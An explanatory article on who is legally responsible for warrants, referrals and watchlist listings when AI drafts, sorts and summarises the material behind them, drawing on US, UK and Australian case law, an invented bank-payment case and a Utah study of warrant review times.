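# Human responsibility for warrants, referrals and listings in AI-assisted intelligence work

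## What are warrants, referrals and listings, and where does AI enter the work behind them?

Police forces, border agencies, financial investigators and intelligence services collect information about very large numbers of people, and a small part of it leads to an official act against one of them, such as a warrant, referral or listing. A *warrant* is formal authorisation from a judge, minister or other empowered official to do something otherwise unlawful, such as search a home or intercept messages. A *referral* formally passes a person or case to another authority that may act on it, as when a bank reports a customer to a financial intelligence unit or police send a file to prosecutors. A *listing* places a person or organisation on an official list that carries consequences, such as a terrorist watchlist, a no-fly list or a sanctions list.

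Each act has a *signer*, the person whose approval gives it official effect. Software now does much of the work before the signature. It picks out payments and faces, links records, ranks cases, summarises files and writes first drafts. A *recommendation* is any AI output that points towards a decision, whether a score, match, ranking, summary or draft. The definition is broad because a summary that leaves out an inconvenient invoice can influence a signer as much as a risk score can. The signer remains answerable for the act even if software chose most of the information they saw.

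### What the three acts do in law

A *binding decision* is one that itself changes someone's legal position. A warrant, for example, lets officers enter a home, which would usually be unlawful without one, and removes the householder's right to keep them out. Most listings are binding decisions too. When the US Treasury puts a company on its sanctions list, American banks must immediately block any of the company's money they hold.

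A referral usually doesn't oblige the authority that receives it to act. A prosecutor who receives a police file may decline to charge, and a financial intelligence unit may never open a bank's report. But a referral starts a process that can end in a charge, a warrant or a listing, and its contents shape what the next authority believes. Police Professional's *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* (2026) reports that a detective in Derbyshire, England, is under criminal investigation over allegations of instructing a chatbot to produce case paperwork in ways intended to influence charging decisions. The detective had not been charged when the article appeared in August, but several rape convictions are now under review.

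Signers apply different standards to different acts. For American searches, the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) explains that the Constitution requires a search to be reasonable, which ordinarily means a warrant supported by probable cause. *Probable cause* means facts that give a fair probability that a search will turn up evidence or that the person committed a crime. The Supreme Court has refused to define it as a percentage. *Reasonable suspicion* is a lower standard, but it still requires specific facts about the person, not just a hunch.

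It is debatable whether an AI score alone could meet the legal standard. The UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, quoted in Privacy International (2025), wrote that "AI assessments by themselves should not be seen as a basis for reasonable suspicion", because the predictions are probabilistic. This is advice to governments and does not bind courts. The reason given also does not fully support the conclusion, since an informant's tip is only probably true as well. A better reason is that a score reflects how people with similar data tend to behave, while the legal standard concerns facts about the individual.

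In the United States those facts reach the judge in an *affidavit*, a sworn written statement supporting a warrant application. The judge normally rules from the affidavit alone. The Congressional Research Service describes a September 2025 case in which federal investigators wanted to identify a child exploitation suspect whom they knew only by an online username. The suspect had told an undercover investigator about asking ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met a character from *Star Trek*. Prosecutors used that prompt to specify the unknown user, and the warrant compelled OpenAI to disclose the user's name and account details.

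British law divides decisions on warrants for the most intrusive powers between two people. *Authorisations*, a guide from the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which oversees covert powers in the UK, calls this the "double lock". A minister or chief officer must first conclude that a warrant is necessary, for national security, economic wellbeing or the fight against serious crime, and proportionate to its aim. A Judicial Commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge, then reviews those conclusions and must approve the warrant before it can be issued. In an urgent case, such as an immediate threat to life, the commissioner reviews the warrant after it is issued and may quash it.

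| Act | Who signs | Standard | What happens at once | Does the person learn of it? | How to challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warrant: US search | A judge or magistrate | Probable cause, on a sworn statement | Officers may search the named place | Usually when the search takes place; a court can allow delay | Ask the trial court to exclude the evidence |
| Warrant: UK interception | A minister, with a Judicial Commissioner's approval | Necessity and proportionality | Interception may begin | Usually not | Complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal |
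| Referral: US bank's suspicious activity report | A bank compliance officer | The bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect wrongdoing | Nothing binding; investigators can read the report | No; the law forbids the bank to tell the customer | No direct route; the person can contest what follows |
| Referral: police file to prosecutors, England and Wales | An investigating officer, often with a supervisor | Police judge that the evidence could meet the prosecutors' charging test | Nothing binding; a prosecutor considers a charge | Usually, after arrest or interview | Contest any charge in court |
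| Listing: US terrorist watchlist | An official at the FBI-run screening centre, on another agency's nomination | Reasonable suspicion of links to terrorism; more for the no-fly list | Extra screening, or a bar on boarding | Usually not; citizens and permanent residents barred from flying can ask | A government redress programme, then the courts |
| Listing: US sanctions | A senior Treasury official | Reason to believe that the person meets the sanctions criteria | Banks block the person's assets | Yes, on publication, with no warning beforehand | Petition the Treasury, or sue |

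Except with the police file, officials normally take these steps without hearing from the person concerned. *Assessing digital & AI evidence in warrant applications*, guidance from the National Center for State Courts, acknowledges that American judges must often rule on warrants quickly, and sometimes after hearing only one side. Someone under interception or on a watchlist may never find out. The signer is then often the last person who could notice a mistake, which is one reason legal systems call for a human in that role.

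### What AI does at each stage

Agencies divide intelligence work in different ways. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence for Intelligence Analysis* (Blanchard and Taddeo, 2023) summarises it as a cycle of direction, where a decision-maker sets priorities, then collection, processing, analysis, dissemination and feedback. A case that ends in a signature can be described in five stages, all of which now involve AI: officials collect information, sort it, analyse what remains, draft a document and submit it to someone for decision.

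Licence-plate readers are one example of AI in collection. These cameras photograph passing vehicles, and police can search the stored images. According to the Congressional Research Service, at least some of them reportedly use AI to read the plate or choose the best picture, and one company offers searches by description, such as "white F-150 with a ladder in the back", which an officer can run without a plate number or a name.

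The volume is greatest in sorting. FBI Director Kash Patel wrote in May 2026 that the bureau's national tip line uses AI to transcribe each call, draft a summary and look for related threats. Every tip also receives a "lead value", so that examiners see the most threatening calls first. Patel credits the process with helping to stop an attack on a North Carolina preschool. To explain AI's appeal, he writes that the data from a single search warrant can include 180,000 messages and occupy six or seven analysts for four or five weeks. He puts the accuracy of the bureau's machine translation at roughly 80% and writes that linguists can concentrate on the remaining 20%, but they can do so only if they know which parts are wrong.

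US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) also uses a language model to summarise and categorise tips from the web. *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*, an entry in the Department of Homeland Security's 2025 inventory of AI uses, classes this as "not high-impact". The White House budget office reserves the high-impact label for AI whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions with legal or other significant effects on rights or safety, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). A tip summary arguably falls outside that definition, since an analyst then reads the tip. But a tip that ends up at the bottom of the queue may never lead to a decision, even though nobody chose to set it aside.

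The CIA has publicly gone furthest in using AI for analysis. Deputy Director Michael Ellis disclosed in April 2026 that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes the report as produced without human involvement. Ellis also promised analysts AI "coworkers" that would help draft key judgments, an assessment's main conclusions, without doing the thinking for them, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Drafting a key judgment is hard to separate from making one. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's own journal, warns that AI-generated assessments sound authoritative and that analysts may give them too much weight. This is a form of *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's output and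 overlook or discount evidence against it. Experimenters have studied this bias in people who make decisions with machine advice.

As one precaution, the US agency that analyses satellite imagery labels its automated products "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence), its director told a conference that Breaking Defense covered in June 2025. The label helps as long as it stays with the product, but an analyst who copies the conclusion into a new document may leave it out.

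Courts already receive police reports drafted with AI. Draft One, made by the body-camera company Axon, turns an officer's recorded audio into a draft report, and in Arizona such reports can help determine whether there is probable cause to keep someone in jail. In one of these cases, Daniel Fenzel, a court commissioner in Maricopa County, found probable cause for misdemeanour allegations but gave the evidence limited weight. ABC15's *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* reported that he had too little information about how much of the narrative the AI had contributed. Police forces in England and Wales have been told to pause some uses of generative AI, including for court statements, while the UK government's *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime* announces pilots in up to ten forces to triage and summarise digital evidence.

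There are fewer examples of AI use in the decision itself. Wu (2026), in *Judges using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings*, describes a federal judge in Texas, Xavier Rodriguez, who prepares for hearings, not warrants, by feeding court filings into a tool that returns a timeline of the case. In Britain, IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) records more than 300,000 authorised applications and warrants in a year. In it, IPCO undertakes to keep a human in the loop and not to outsource its decisions to AI. That undertaking covers only the last stage, but IPCO also means to oversee AI tools that public authorities use to support the applications they send to it.

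Published examples also understate the total number of AI uses. The FBI listed 50 in its public inventory in January 2026, but by August its chief AI officer was citing 139 approved uses, according to FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026).

### An invented case, from payment to search

Suppose Ellen Brandt, who sells used farm machinery in Ohio, wires $14,200 to a parts dealer in Turkey one day in March. Her bank's monitoring software makes the first cut, scoring about two million payments that day and flagging 600. It flags hers because the amount is unusual for her account and smugglers of restricted goods have used the same route. No person has looked at the payments the software passed over, so nobody can later judge whether hers was unusual by comparison.

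A compliance officer opens the alert and sees a machine-written summary of the account beside it. The summary mentions two earlier payments to the same dealer but omits Brandt's note on the wire form, "gearbox, invoice to follow". That omission is the second cut. The officer has a long queue, finds the summary convincing and files a suspicious activity report. The report is a referral, and no one tells Brandt about it.

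Software at the federal agency that receives the report moves it towards the top of the queue because the dealer's name resembles that of a man whom investigators suspect of buying aircraft parts for a sanctioned country. The match score is 0.87. The screen shows the analyst only this best match and leaves out four other men with similar names, which makes a third cut. She could search for them but doesn't, which is a common form of automation bias, in which a person stops looking even though nothing on the screen is false. The agency then subpoenas Brandt's bank records. It needs no warrant because the Supreme Court held in 1976 that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in records stored with his bank.

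An agent then uses a drafting tool to turn the analyst's notes into a nine-page affidavit, in which the 0.87 match becomes "a known procurement agent". This fourth cut removes the uncertainty and any mention of the software that measured it. The affidavit also omits the bank's report, because US law keeps such reports confidential. The agent reads the draft, corrects two dates and swears to it. A magistrate judge reads the nine orderly pages, finds probable cause, as most judges would, and signs the warrant. The next morning agents search Brandt's house and take her computers and a box of paperwork, in which they find an invoice for a gearbox.

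Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University, expects police to ask AI for the most likely suspect and then check the answer. "We've never started with an answer and made people work backwards," he says in The Spokesman-Review's *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind*. This overstates the change, since informants have always named suspects, but a detective can ask an informant how he knows. Simon Thorne, a computing lecturer, points out in Police Professional that an AI system's explanation of its answer may be more generated text rather than a record of how the system reached it.

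### Deciding, approving and monitoring

Every organisation in Brandt's case could truthfully say that a human was involved, so it matters what the human did. A person *makes* a decision by working from the evidence to a conclusion. A person *approves* a decision when they are given both the conclusion and the reasons for it, and can only accept it, refuse it or send it back. A person *monitors* a system when it acts by itself and they step in only if something looks wrong, like the bank employee who watches how many alerts the software raises each day but never opens one.

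A person who approves someone else's decision can still be a strong check on it. Under the British double lock, the minister decides and the Judicial Commissioner approves, but the commissioner is trained in how agencies use each power, applies a defined test and can demand more information before approving. A formal power to decide does not guarantee a strong check either. An American magistrate legally decides whether probable cause exists, but in practice receives one side's finished argument.

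People can also move from one role to another, such as from author to approver, while the paperwork stays the same. In Warren, Michigan, where police have been trying out Draft One, officers need to write only 10% of a report's narrative but must attest to all of it. The city's police commissioner accepted as fair a reporter's description of AI doing the bulk of the writing and the officer reviewing it, according to WXYZ's *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports*. As a safeguard, the software plants deliberate errors for officers to find and delete, such as a suspect with an alibi "involving a time loop". Catching such an error shows that an officer has read the page, but not that the rest of the report matches what happened. Thorne similarly distinguishes someone who finds that a text looks reasonable from someone who checks it against the underlying evidence.

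The signer ought to supply *meaningful human involvement*, which means participation by a person who has the information, competence, time and authority to reach a different result. Signers may have less time in future. One of the main concerns in IPCO (2025) is that AI may increase the number of people whom authorities can investigate, and more investigations are likely to mean more applications to read. Brandt's judge had the authority and competence, and perhaps the time, but lacked information, namely four other names and a line about a gearbox.

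## Why does the law ask a person to decide?

The judge who signed the warrant for Ellen Brandt's house knew less about her than the agent who applied for it. American law still gives the decision to the judge because the judge has no stake in the investigation. Other rules concern what an official must do personally before signing, and an Australian court has considered whether a decision requires a human mind.

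### A signer outside the investigation

In *Johnson v. United States* (1948), officers standing outside a hotel room smelled burning opium. They went in without a warrant and without knowing who was there, arrested the only occupant, and found opium and smoking apparatus. Although the officers had been right about the opium, the US Supreme Court overturned the conviction. It held that a judicial officer must normally decide when privacy gives way to a search, and that nothing exceptional had stopped the police from seeking a warrant.

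Later courts still repeat Justice Robert Jackson's explanation, quoted in a 1964 case on the legal information site Justia. The Fourth Amendment, which limits searches, lets police draw the usual inferences from evidence. But a "neutral and detached magistrate" has to draw the inference that justifies a search, because an officer is engaged in "the often competitive enterprise of ferreting out crime". After weeks of hoping for sufficient evidence, even a detective who reasons well may conclude too early that there is enough.

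In 1964 the attorney general of New Hampshire took personal charge of a murder investigation. He and the officers on the case met and concluded that there was enough evidence to search Edward Coolidge's two cars. The police chief applied under oath for a warrant, and the attorney general signed it himself, acting as a justice of the peace, as state law allowed. He later led the prosecution. The state argued that he had in fact been neutral, and that any magistrate would have signed on the same evidence. In *Coolidge v. New Hampshire* (1971) the U.S. Supreme Court rejected both arguments. It declined to examine whether he had actually been fair, because nobody can be expected to stay neutral about their own investigation, and it held that good evidence could not make a warrant valid if the wrong person had signed it.

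Money can also compromise a signer's neutrality. The textbook chapter *Fourth Amendment* describes *Connally v. Georgia* (1977), in which the Supreme Court held that a justice of the peace was not neutral because he received a fee for each warrant he issued and nothing for those he refused.

The person who signs a warrant need not be a lawyer. In Tampa, Florida, clerks of the municipal court could issue arrest warrants for breaches of city ordinances, such as trespass or drunkenness. The clerks were civil servants who needed no legal training. A man arrested for impaired driving on a clerk's warrant argued that only a judicial officer could issue one. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *Shadwick v. City of Tampa* (1972). It held that a magistrate must be neutral and detached, and must be able to determine whether probable cause exists. The clerks met the first test because they worked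 for the court and had no connection with the police. On the second, the Court presumed that they could recognise evidence of drunkenness or trespass, and noted that juries of laypeople decide harder questions every day. It also suggested that a clerk might read an application more carefully than a judge with a crowded docket, who may spend only minutes on it.

*Shadwick* doesn't settle whether a machine could qualify. Read literally, both tests could fit a computer program, since a court could own the program and keep it away from the police, and researchers could measure how well it recognised probable cause. But the Court assumed that a magistrate is a person who holds public office, and it expressly left open whether a state could give the power to issue warrants to someone entirely outside the judicial branch. The case does show that in American law the signer's independence and ability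 have mattered more than professional standing.

A signer can also start out neutral and stop being so. In 1976 a town justice in New York watched two films that an investigator had bought at an adult bookstore, concluded that they were obscene and signed a two-page warrant that left most of the list of things to seize blank. He then joined ten police officers and prosecution staff for a search of nearly six hours. He watched 23 films for two or three minutes each, looked at some magazines for as little as ten seconds, and told the officers to take "similar" items too. By the time police had filled in the list at their barracks that night, the warrant had grown to 16 pages, and the justice later admitted that he could not verify it.

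In *Lo-Ji Sales, Inc. v. New York* (1979) the Supreme Court held a search unlawful. The record showed that the town justice who issued the warrant had become part of a police operation, so the Court could rule without doubting his sincerity. He had also signed the warrant before most of the decisions about what to seize were made. A warrant that let investigators' software pick out "similar" files after a judge had signed it would arguably have the same defect.

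### Warrants that an agency signs for itself

Agency officials, not judges, sign the *administrative warrants* that American immigration officers use to arrest people. If an immigration judge has ordered someone deported, the document is Form I-205, a warrant of removal. For years ICE told its officers that this form let them make an arrest but not enter a home without consent. Its acting director, Todd Lyons, reversed that advice in a memo dated 12 May 2025, which Whistleblower Aid's *Anonymous Whistleblower Disclosure* (2026) made public. Under the memo, officers must still knock, announce themselves and give the occupants a chance to open the door. If they are refused entry, they may use "a necessary and reasonable amount of force" to get in. The memo does not apply to other people's homes or to the federal Central District of California, where a court had already ruled against the agency.

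A spokeswoman for the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department, told the Washington Examiner, in *Memo authorizes ICE officers sweeping power to forcibly enter homes*, that everyone concerned has had full due process and a final order from an immigration judge, and that the officers who issue these warrants have found probable cause. The department also relies on *Abel v. United States* (1960), in which the Supreme Court spoke approvingly of the long history of administrative arrests for deportation. Andrew Arthur, a former immigration judge, told The Washington Stand that no procedure exists for getting a federal judge's warrant for a civil immigration arrest, and that applications for millions of people would overwhelm the courts.

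The neutrality cases are a serious obstacle to that position. Kerr (2026), a law professor at Berkeley, points out in *Can ICE Enter a Home to Make an Arrest* that *Abel* came before *Coolidge* and *Shadwick*, and before a 1980 ruling that police need a judicial warrant to enter a home for an arrest. Immigration judges also work for the executive branch, so even the deportation order comes from the same branch that is seeking to enter the home. Kerr tentatively concludes that the policy is probably unconstitutional but that the department's position is not frivolous.

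Just Security's *ICE Administrative Warrants and the Fourth Amendment* objects on more practical grounds that a deportation order establishes that the government may remove someone, but not that the person lives at a particular address or is at home. Raids go wrong when officers are mistaken about those facts. One of the whistleblowers described mismatched names and identification numbers in immigration records, which ICE's removal officers have no systematic way to correct. A supervisor who signs a warrant based on those records is poorly placed to notice the mismatch, and would be no better placed if software had matched the records.

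Few courts have ruled on home entry. In the California case, decided in 2024, the judge counted 52 categories of immigration officer with power to issue arrest warrants and held that their warrants lacked the independent assurance the Fourth Amendment requires. A Texas judge had read *Abel* the opposite way in 2021, but the officers in that case ordered a man out of his motor home and never went in. The appeal court left the question "for another day". In January 2026 a federal judge in Minnesota ordered the release of a Liberian man after officers broke down his door, according to Davis Vanguard's *Judge Rules ICE’s Warrantless Home Entries Unconstitutional* (2026).

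Advocacy groups have challenged the memo itself in Massachusetts, and in June 2026 they asked the court for partial summary judgment in a motion published by Lawyers for Civil Rights (2026). The department argues that the groups have suffered no injury, as Law360's *DHS Says Warrantless Entry Challengers Lack Injury* reports. Six people who say agents entered their homes under the policy filed a separate proposed class action in Washington, according to Bloomberg Law's *DHS Sued for Warrantless Home Entries in Immigration Enforcement* (2026).

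A street arrest in Brooklyn suggests how little a signature from inside the agency can add as a check. Manríquez (2026) reports in *Judge Rules ICE Cannot Use Admin. Warrants to Detain Immigrants* that ICE officers carrying a photograph of someone else stopped a Guatemalan man outside a petrol station at 6:34 one evening in August 2026. Within 13 minutes they had written a warrant in his name, and three minutes later he was in custody. A federal judge ordered his release in October, ruling that the power to detain him began only when the government filed its case with an immigration court.

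Signatures from inside the agency matter more because people have few remedies after an unlawful entry. Kerr thinks that a person probably can't sue federal agents for damages for unlawfully entering their home, since the Supreme Court has cut back such claims. Excluding evidence, the usual remedy in a criminal trial, rarely helps either, because the government needs only custody of the person to deport them.

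### When the official must decide in person

An independent decision-maker is no use if they leave the decision to somebody else. The leading American case on this arose in the early 1930s, when the Secretary of Agriculture fixed the maximum fees that livestock agents at the Kansas City stockyards could charge. An examiner had taken thousands of pages of testimony, and an acting secretary had heard the oral argument. The agents alleged that the Secretary who made the order had neither heard nor read any of it and had only consulted his staff.

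In *Morgan v. United States* (1936) the Supreme Court held that an order could not stand if the official who made it had not considered the evidence. "The one who decides must hear," wrote Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes, though the official need not hear the testimony in person. An examiner may take the evidence and assistants may sift and analyse it, provided that the official who decides considers and appraises it. A machine-written summary could presumably replace an assistant's on the same condition, but it would not excuse an official who had read only the conclusion.

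British law starts from the assumption that a responsible official may act in a minister's name. During the Second World War, an official at the Ministry of Works requisitioned a food factory belonging to a company called Carltona, which complained that no minister had considered the matter. The Court of Appeal rejected the complaint in *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works* (1943). Lord Greene explained that ministers have too many functions to perform each one personally, so the law treats the official's decision as the minister's own. The minister answers for it to Parliament.

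Modern government depends on the *Carltona* principle, under which an official's decision counts as the minister's. Lord Greene's reasoning relied on ministers choosing officials of suitable seniority and competence and answering for that choice. A minister can answer to Parliament for installing a program, but it is much less clear that the program's output becomes the minister's decision as an assistant secretary's does. Departments may still be tempted to treat their software as one more official.

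Some powers are too serious for a minister to leave to others under *Carltona*. In July 1973 a junior minister signed an order for the detention without trial of Gerry Adams, later leader of the Irish republican party Sinn Féin. Adams twice tried to escape, and a court convicted him of attempting to escape from lawful custody. Government papers that emerged decades later indicated that the Secretary of State for Northern Ireland had never personally considered the case.

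In *R v Adams* (2020) the UK Supreme Court quashed the convictions because the custody had not been lawful. The legislation referred to the Secretary of State making the order but allowed a junior minister to sign it, and the court inferred that Parliament had deliberately separated the two acts. It also gave weight to the seriousness of detaining someone without trial. Lawyers who thought the judgment undermined *Carltona* criticised it strongly, and in 2023 Parliament legislated to treat such detention orders as valid. The reasoning still explains why a properly signed document may record a decision that the right person never took.

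The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 avoids that uncertainty for the interception of communications. Under section 30, a Secretary of State must personally decide to issue a warrant and then sign it. If signing isn't reasonably practicable, a designated senior official may sign instead, but only when the minister has personally and expressly authorised the warrant, and the document must record this. A Judicial Commissioner then reviews the decision under the double lock. The Act does not regulate how much of the reading and weighing staff or software may do beforehand, but it would be hard to say that a minister who approved a list of names without considering the cases had decided them.

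### Can a computer's output be a decision?

An Australian taxpayer, Pintarich, owed a large sum in tax and interest. In December 2014 he received a letter from the tax office stating that it would accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, including interest. He borrowed money and paid. The tax office later demanded more interest and explained that the letter was a mistake. An official had entered information into a template system, which produced wording he had not intended, and nobody had decided to waive the remaining interest.

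In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of the three judges on the Full Federal Court sided with the tax office. They held that a decision ordinarily requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and some outward expression of it. The letter expressed a conclusion that no one had reached, so there was no decision for the taxpayer to rely on.

Justice Duncan Kerr dissented. He argued that the law's idea of a decision had to change because technology now allows some or all of an agency's decision-making to happen without human mental input. He also thought that people must be able to rely on what looks like an official decision, because otherwise an agency could send out a computer-generated letter and disown it when it proved inconvenient.

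Because a program can't reach a conclusion in the required sense, the majority's rule let the agency escape the consequences of its own software, and the citizen lost. That is an awkward result for a rule that sounds like a protection against machines. The dissent protects people who receive a favourable letter, but applied carelessly it could also give legal force to an unfavourable output that no official had considered. One solution is to hold an agency to its outward act whenever someone reasonably relies on it, while still requiring a person to decide before the agency imposes a burden. Legislatures can also settle the question by statute. Australia's Migration Act lets the minister arrange for computer programs to make certain decisions, and treats the results as the minister's own. European data protection law instead restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing.

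### The closed door of the decision-maker's mind

*Morgan* requires the official to consider the evidence, and the *Pintarich* majority requires a mental process. Enforcing either rule requires finding out what the official thought, which American courts seldom allow. The stockyards dispute in *Morgan* returned to the Supreme Court several times, and at a trial during that dispute, lawyers questioned the Secretary of Agriculture at length about how much of the record he had studied and what he had discussed with his staff.

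In *United States v. Morgan* (1941) the Supreme Court held that the Secretary of Agriculture should never have been questioned about how he reached his decision. Justice Felix Frankfurter reasoned that nobody may cross-examine a judge about how he reached a judgment, and that administrators deserve the same respect. There are exceptions. In 1971 the Court accepted that lawyers might question officials after a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour, or where an agency had left no formal findings to review. In 2019 it rejected the Commerce Secretary's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed it was contrived. But a mere suspicion that an official signed without reading is usually not enough to have the official questioned.

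The rule is well justified, because if every losing party could question the decision-maker, senior officials would spend much of their time testifying and would soon stop asking advisers for anything in writing. But it also means that an official can break the 1936 rule with little risk of discovery. Adams succeeded because papers in the archive revealed who had taken part. Software might provide similar evidence more often, since it can record which documents a signer opened and for how long. Using these records wouldn't require anyone to testify about their thoughts, although agencies could argue, for the same reasons, that courts shouldn't examine the records. Such records can prove that a signer never opened the evidence, but not that a signer who opened it gave it any thought.

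### Reasons for a human decision-maker

The cases address which person should sign more often than why a person should sign at all. Legal scholars have tried to explain why, and several of their reasons depend on judging the individual rather than relying on a score based on similar people. Someone's circumstances may include an odd fact that no designer foresaw, like Brandt's note about a gearbox, and a human reader can recognise that it matters.

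The contrast is less sharp than it looks. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argued that people generalise too, and that evidence we think of as individual depends on generalisations about witnesses, documents and motives. A language model can also read a note on a wire form, perhaps more reliably than a tired compliance officer.

A second common argument is that a person can be required to give reasons. A signer who has to explain a decision may discover that the explanation doesn't work, and a stated explanation gives the person affected something to contest. Thorne warned that an AI system's explanation may not show how it reached its answer, but human explanations have the same weakness. A person's reasons do add commitment, because a judge who accepts an argument today will face it again when the next applicant relies on it. In practice, however, magistrates commonly sign warrants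 without writing any reasons, which weakens this argument.

A person can be made to answer for a decision after making it. Parliament can question a minister, voters or a disciplinary body can remove some judges, and prosecutors can charge an agent who lies in an affidavit. None of these sanctions works on a program. The people who built or bought it can answer for the system, but they usually know nothing about the particular search. Human accountability also has gaps. American judges are immune from damages for their judicial acts, even badly mistaken ones, so a magistrate who signs a poor warrant risks little beyond criticism. Answerability is therefore a stronger reason to require a human decision from ministers and police officers than from magistrates, whom courts treat as the model signers.

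Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson give a different kind of reason in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019). They argue that in a democracy, people who judge others should themselves be open to being judged. A juror may one day be a defendant, and police could search a judge's home. An AI system can never be subject to such decisions. They think this matters even if the system reaches better results, because being able to exchange roles is part of what makes judgment legitimate among equals.

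One objection is that the roles are seldom exchangeable in practice. Few magistrates live where police carry out most searches, and no minister seriously expects to appear on a watchlist. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson can reply that the law at least exposes magistrates to the same powers, and that unequal exposure is a reason to choose magistrates from a wider range of people. They cannot show that reversibility prevents mistakes. Their argument doesn't depend on that claim, but it therefore gives readers who care only about outcomes no reason to accept it.

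### The case for letting machines decide

In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), Eugene Volokh argues that how a judge works shouldn't matter if the judgments are good, just as patients want a correct diagnosis whether it comes from a doctor or a computer. He proposes a contest in which a program and human judges write opinions on the same cases, and evaluators rate how persuasive the opinions are without knowing who wrote them. If the program does at least as well as the average human judge, he says, the legal system should be willing to use it. He chooses persuasiveness because lawyers have no agreed set of right answers for hard cases and already assess human judges by their written opinions.

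Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argue in *Regulating by Robot* (2017) that American government could use machine learning quite widely without changing its constitutional principles. People still choose an algorithm's objective, so an agency that uses one hasn't handed over its policy-making. Due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, depends on weighing the private interest at stake, the risk of error and the burden on government. A more accurate algorithm lowers the risk of error, which counts in its favour.

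Both works appeared before language models could draft a usable affidavit, and progress since then has strengthened their case. A program doesn't tire or rush, and police can't look for a more lenient copy of it. Testers can give it the same application 1,000 times with only the suspect's name or neighbourhood changed, an experiment no court could run on its magistrates. Automated review could also extend protection to searches that no judge has to approve, such as the subpoena for Brandt's bank records. If independent review took seconds and cost pennies, legislatures could require it for many intrusions that now receive none.

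Volokh's contest suits appeals better than warrants. An appeal judge has heard both sides, whereas a warrant application usually comes from only one, and approving an incomplete affidavit is a mistake however well the approval is reasoned. The same is true when a human magistrate approves it, so this is more an objection to the test than to the machine.

Measuring accuracy is harder. The share of approved searches that find evidence is an incomplete measure, because nobody learns what the refused searches would have found. Finding evidence also does not prove that a warrant was justified. The officers in *Johnson* found evidence, but their search was still unlawful. For British warrants, the person deciding must also judge proportionality, meaning how much intrusion a given purpose justifies. Coglianese and Lehr accept that humans must choose the objective, and in judging proportionality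 that choice is a large part of the decision.

### What survives a more accurate machine

If a program recognised probable cause better than the best magistrates, and noticed the stray facts that they miss, the argument from competence would favour the machine, and so would most of the argument about individual judgement. The argument about reasons would weaken to the extent that researchers could confirm that the program's explanations matched how it worked. A defence of human signers that rests mainly on machine error will probably weaken as programs improve.

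The need for neutrality applies however accurate a program is, but it doesn't clearly require a human signer. The signer found unacceptable in *Coolidge* was a person. If an investigating agency chooses the program, sets its threshold and can replace it when it refuses too often, the agency is in effect signing its own warrants. An independent court that controlled the program could avoid that problem. The neutrality cases therefore strongly support separating the signer from the investigators, but only weakly support requiring the signer to be a person.

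Answerability and role reversal are reasons to have a person decide, however accurate machines become. Answerability is the more useful of the two in intelligence work, because a target who doesn't know about a decision can't complain about it. Someone identifiable must therefore be able to explain the decision to a commissioner, a court or a parliamentary committee, and that person can do so only if they understood the case when they signed. A minister who adopts a program's conclusion without reading it can still resign over it, but can't explain why the warrant was necessary.

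## How closely do signers read what they approve?

Signers approved documents quickly long before software could draft them. For a study published in 1985, Richard Van Duizend and colleagues watched 84 American warrant proceedings, which took a median of about two minutes and 12 seconds. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) cites that figure and presents the largest quantitative study of warrants so far, covering 33,465 applications that about 3,200 officers made to 119 judges and magistrates in Utah between March 2017 and January 2020. Police had no language models then that could write a usable affidavit, so the data reflect human review without them.

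### Three minutes in Utah

Utah officers apply for warrants online by filling in a template and submitting the affidavit, and the system alerts the judge on call. De Figueiredo and colleagues timed each review from when the judge first opened the document to when the judge decided. Courts elsewhere may record when an application arrived and when a judge decided it, but the document could have sat unopened for hours in between. The Utah measure can still overstate reading time, because it includes any time the judge spends taking a phone call or correcting the warrant.

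The median review took three minutes and three seconds, and one in ten took less than a minute. Judges approved over 93% of applications at first submission and 98% eventually, not counting those that officers withdrew. Refusals took longer, with a median of almost seven minutes. The authors infer that judges open an application expecting to approve it, since a judge checking each legal requirement in turn could refuse as soon as one was missing. But a judge who refuses must give a reason, which probably accounts for some of the extra time.

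Judges who saw the early results objected that some warrants need little reading. Applications to test a suspected drunk driver's blood are nearly identical, and urgent because the body is breaking down the alcohol. Officers also submit batches of similar affidavits for several suspects, or resubmit a refused one with a single correction. The median approval time barely changed when the researchers excluded each group in turn.

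| Approved applications | Median review time |
|---|---|
| All | 2 min 50 s |
| Drink-driving cases only | 1 min 58 s |
| Without drink-driving cases | 3 min 11 s |
| Without near-duplicates | 2 min 38 s |
| First submissions only | 2 min 53 s |

If judges read every word, longer affidavits should also take longer to review. The median affidavit had 979 words, which would take an average adult about four minutes to read. Judges probably read faster, but many approvals were too quick even for someone reading 650 words a minute. The authors conclude that judges skimmed at least half of the approved applications or did not read them in full.

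That conclusion is less damning than it sounds, because about half of a typical affidavit is standard wording, the officer's career history and other material that a judge may reasonably skip. When the researchers used a language model to isolate the facts, the median length fell to 465 words, which an average reader could finish in two minutes. A judge who went straight to the facts could read them properly in the median review time. The quickest approvals are much harder to defend. Excluding drink-driving cases and resubmissions, the applications that judges approved within a minute were about as long as the rest.

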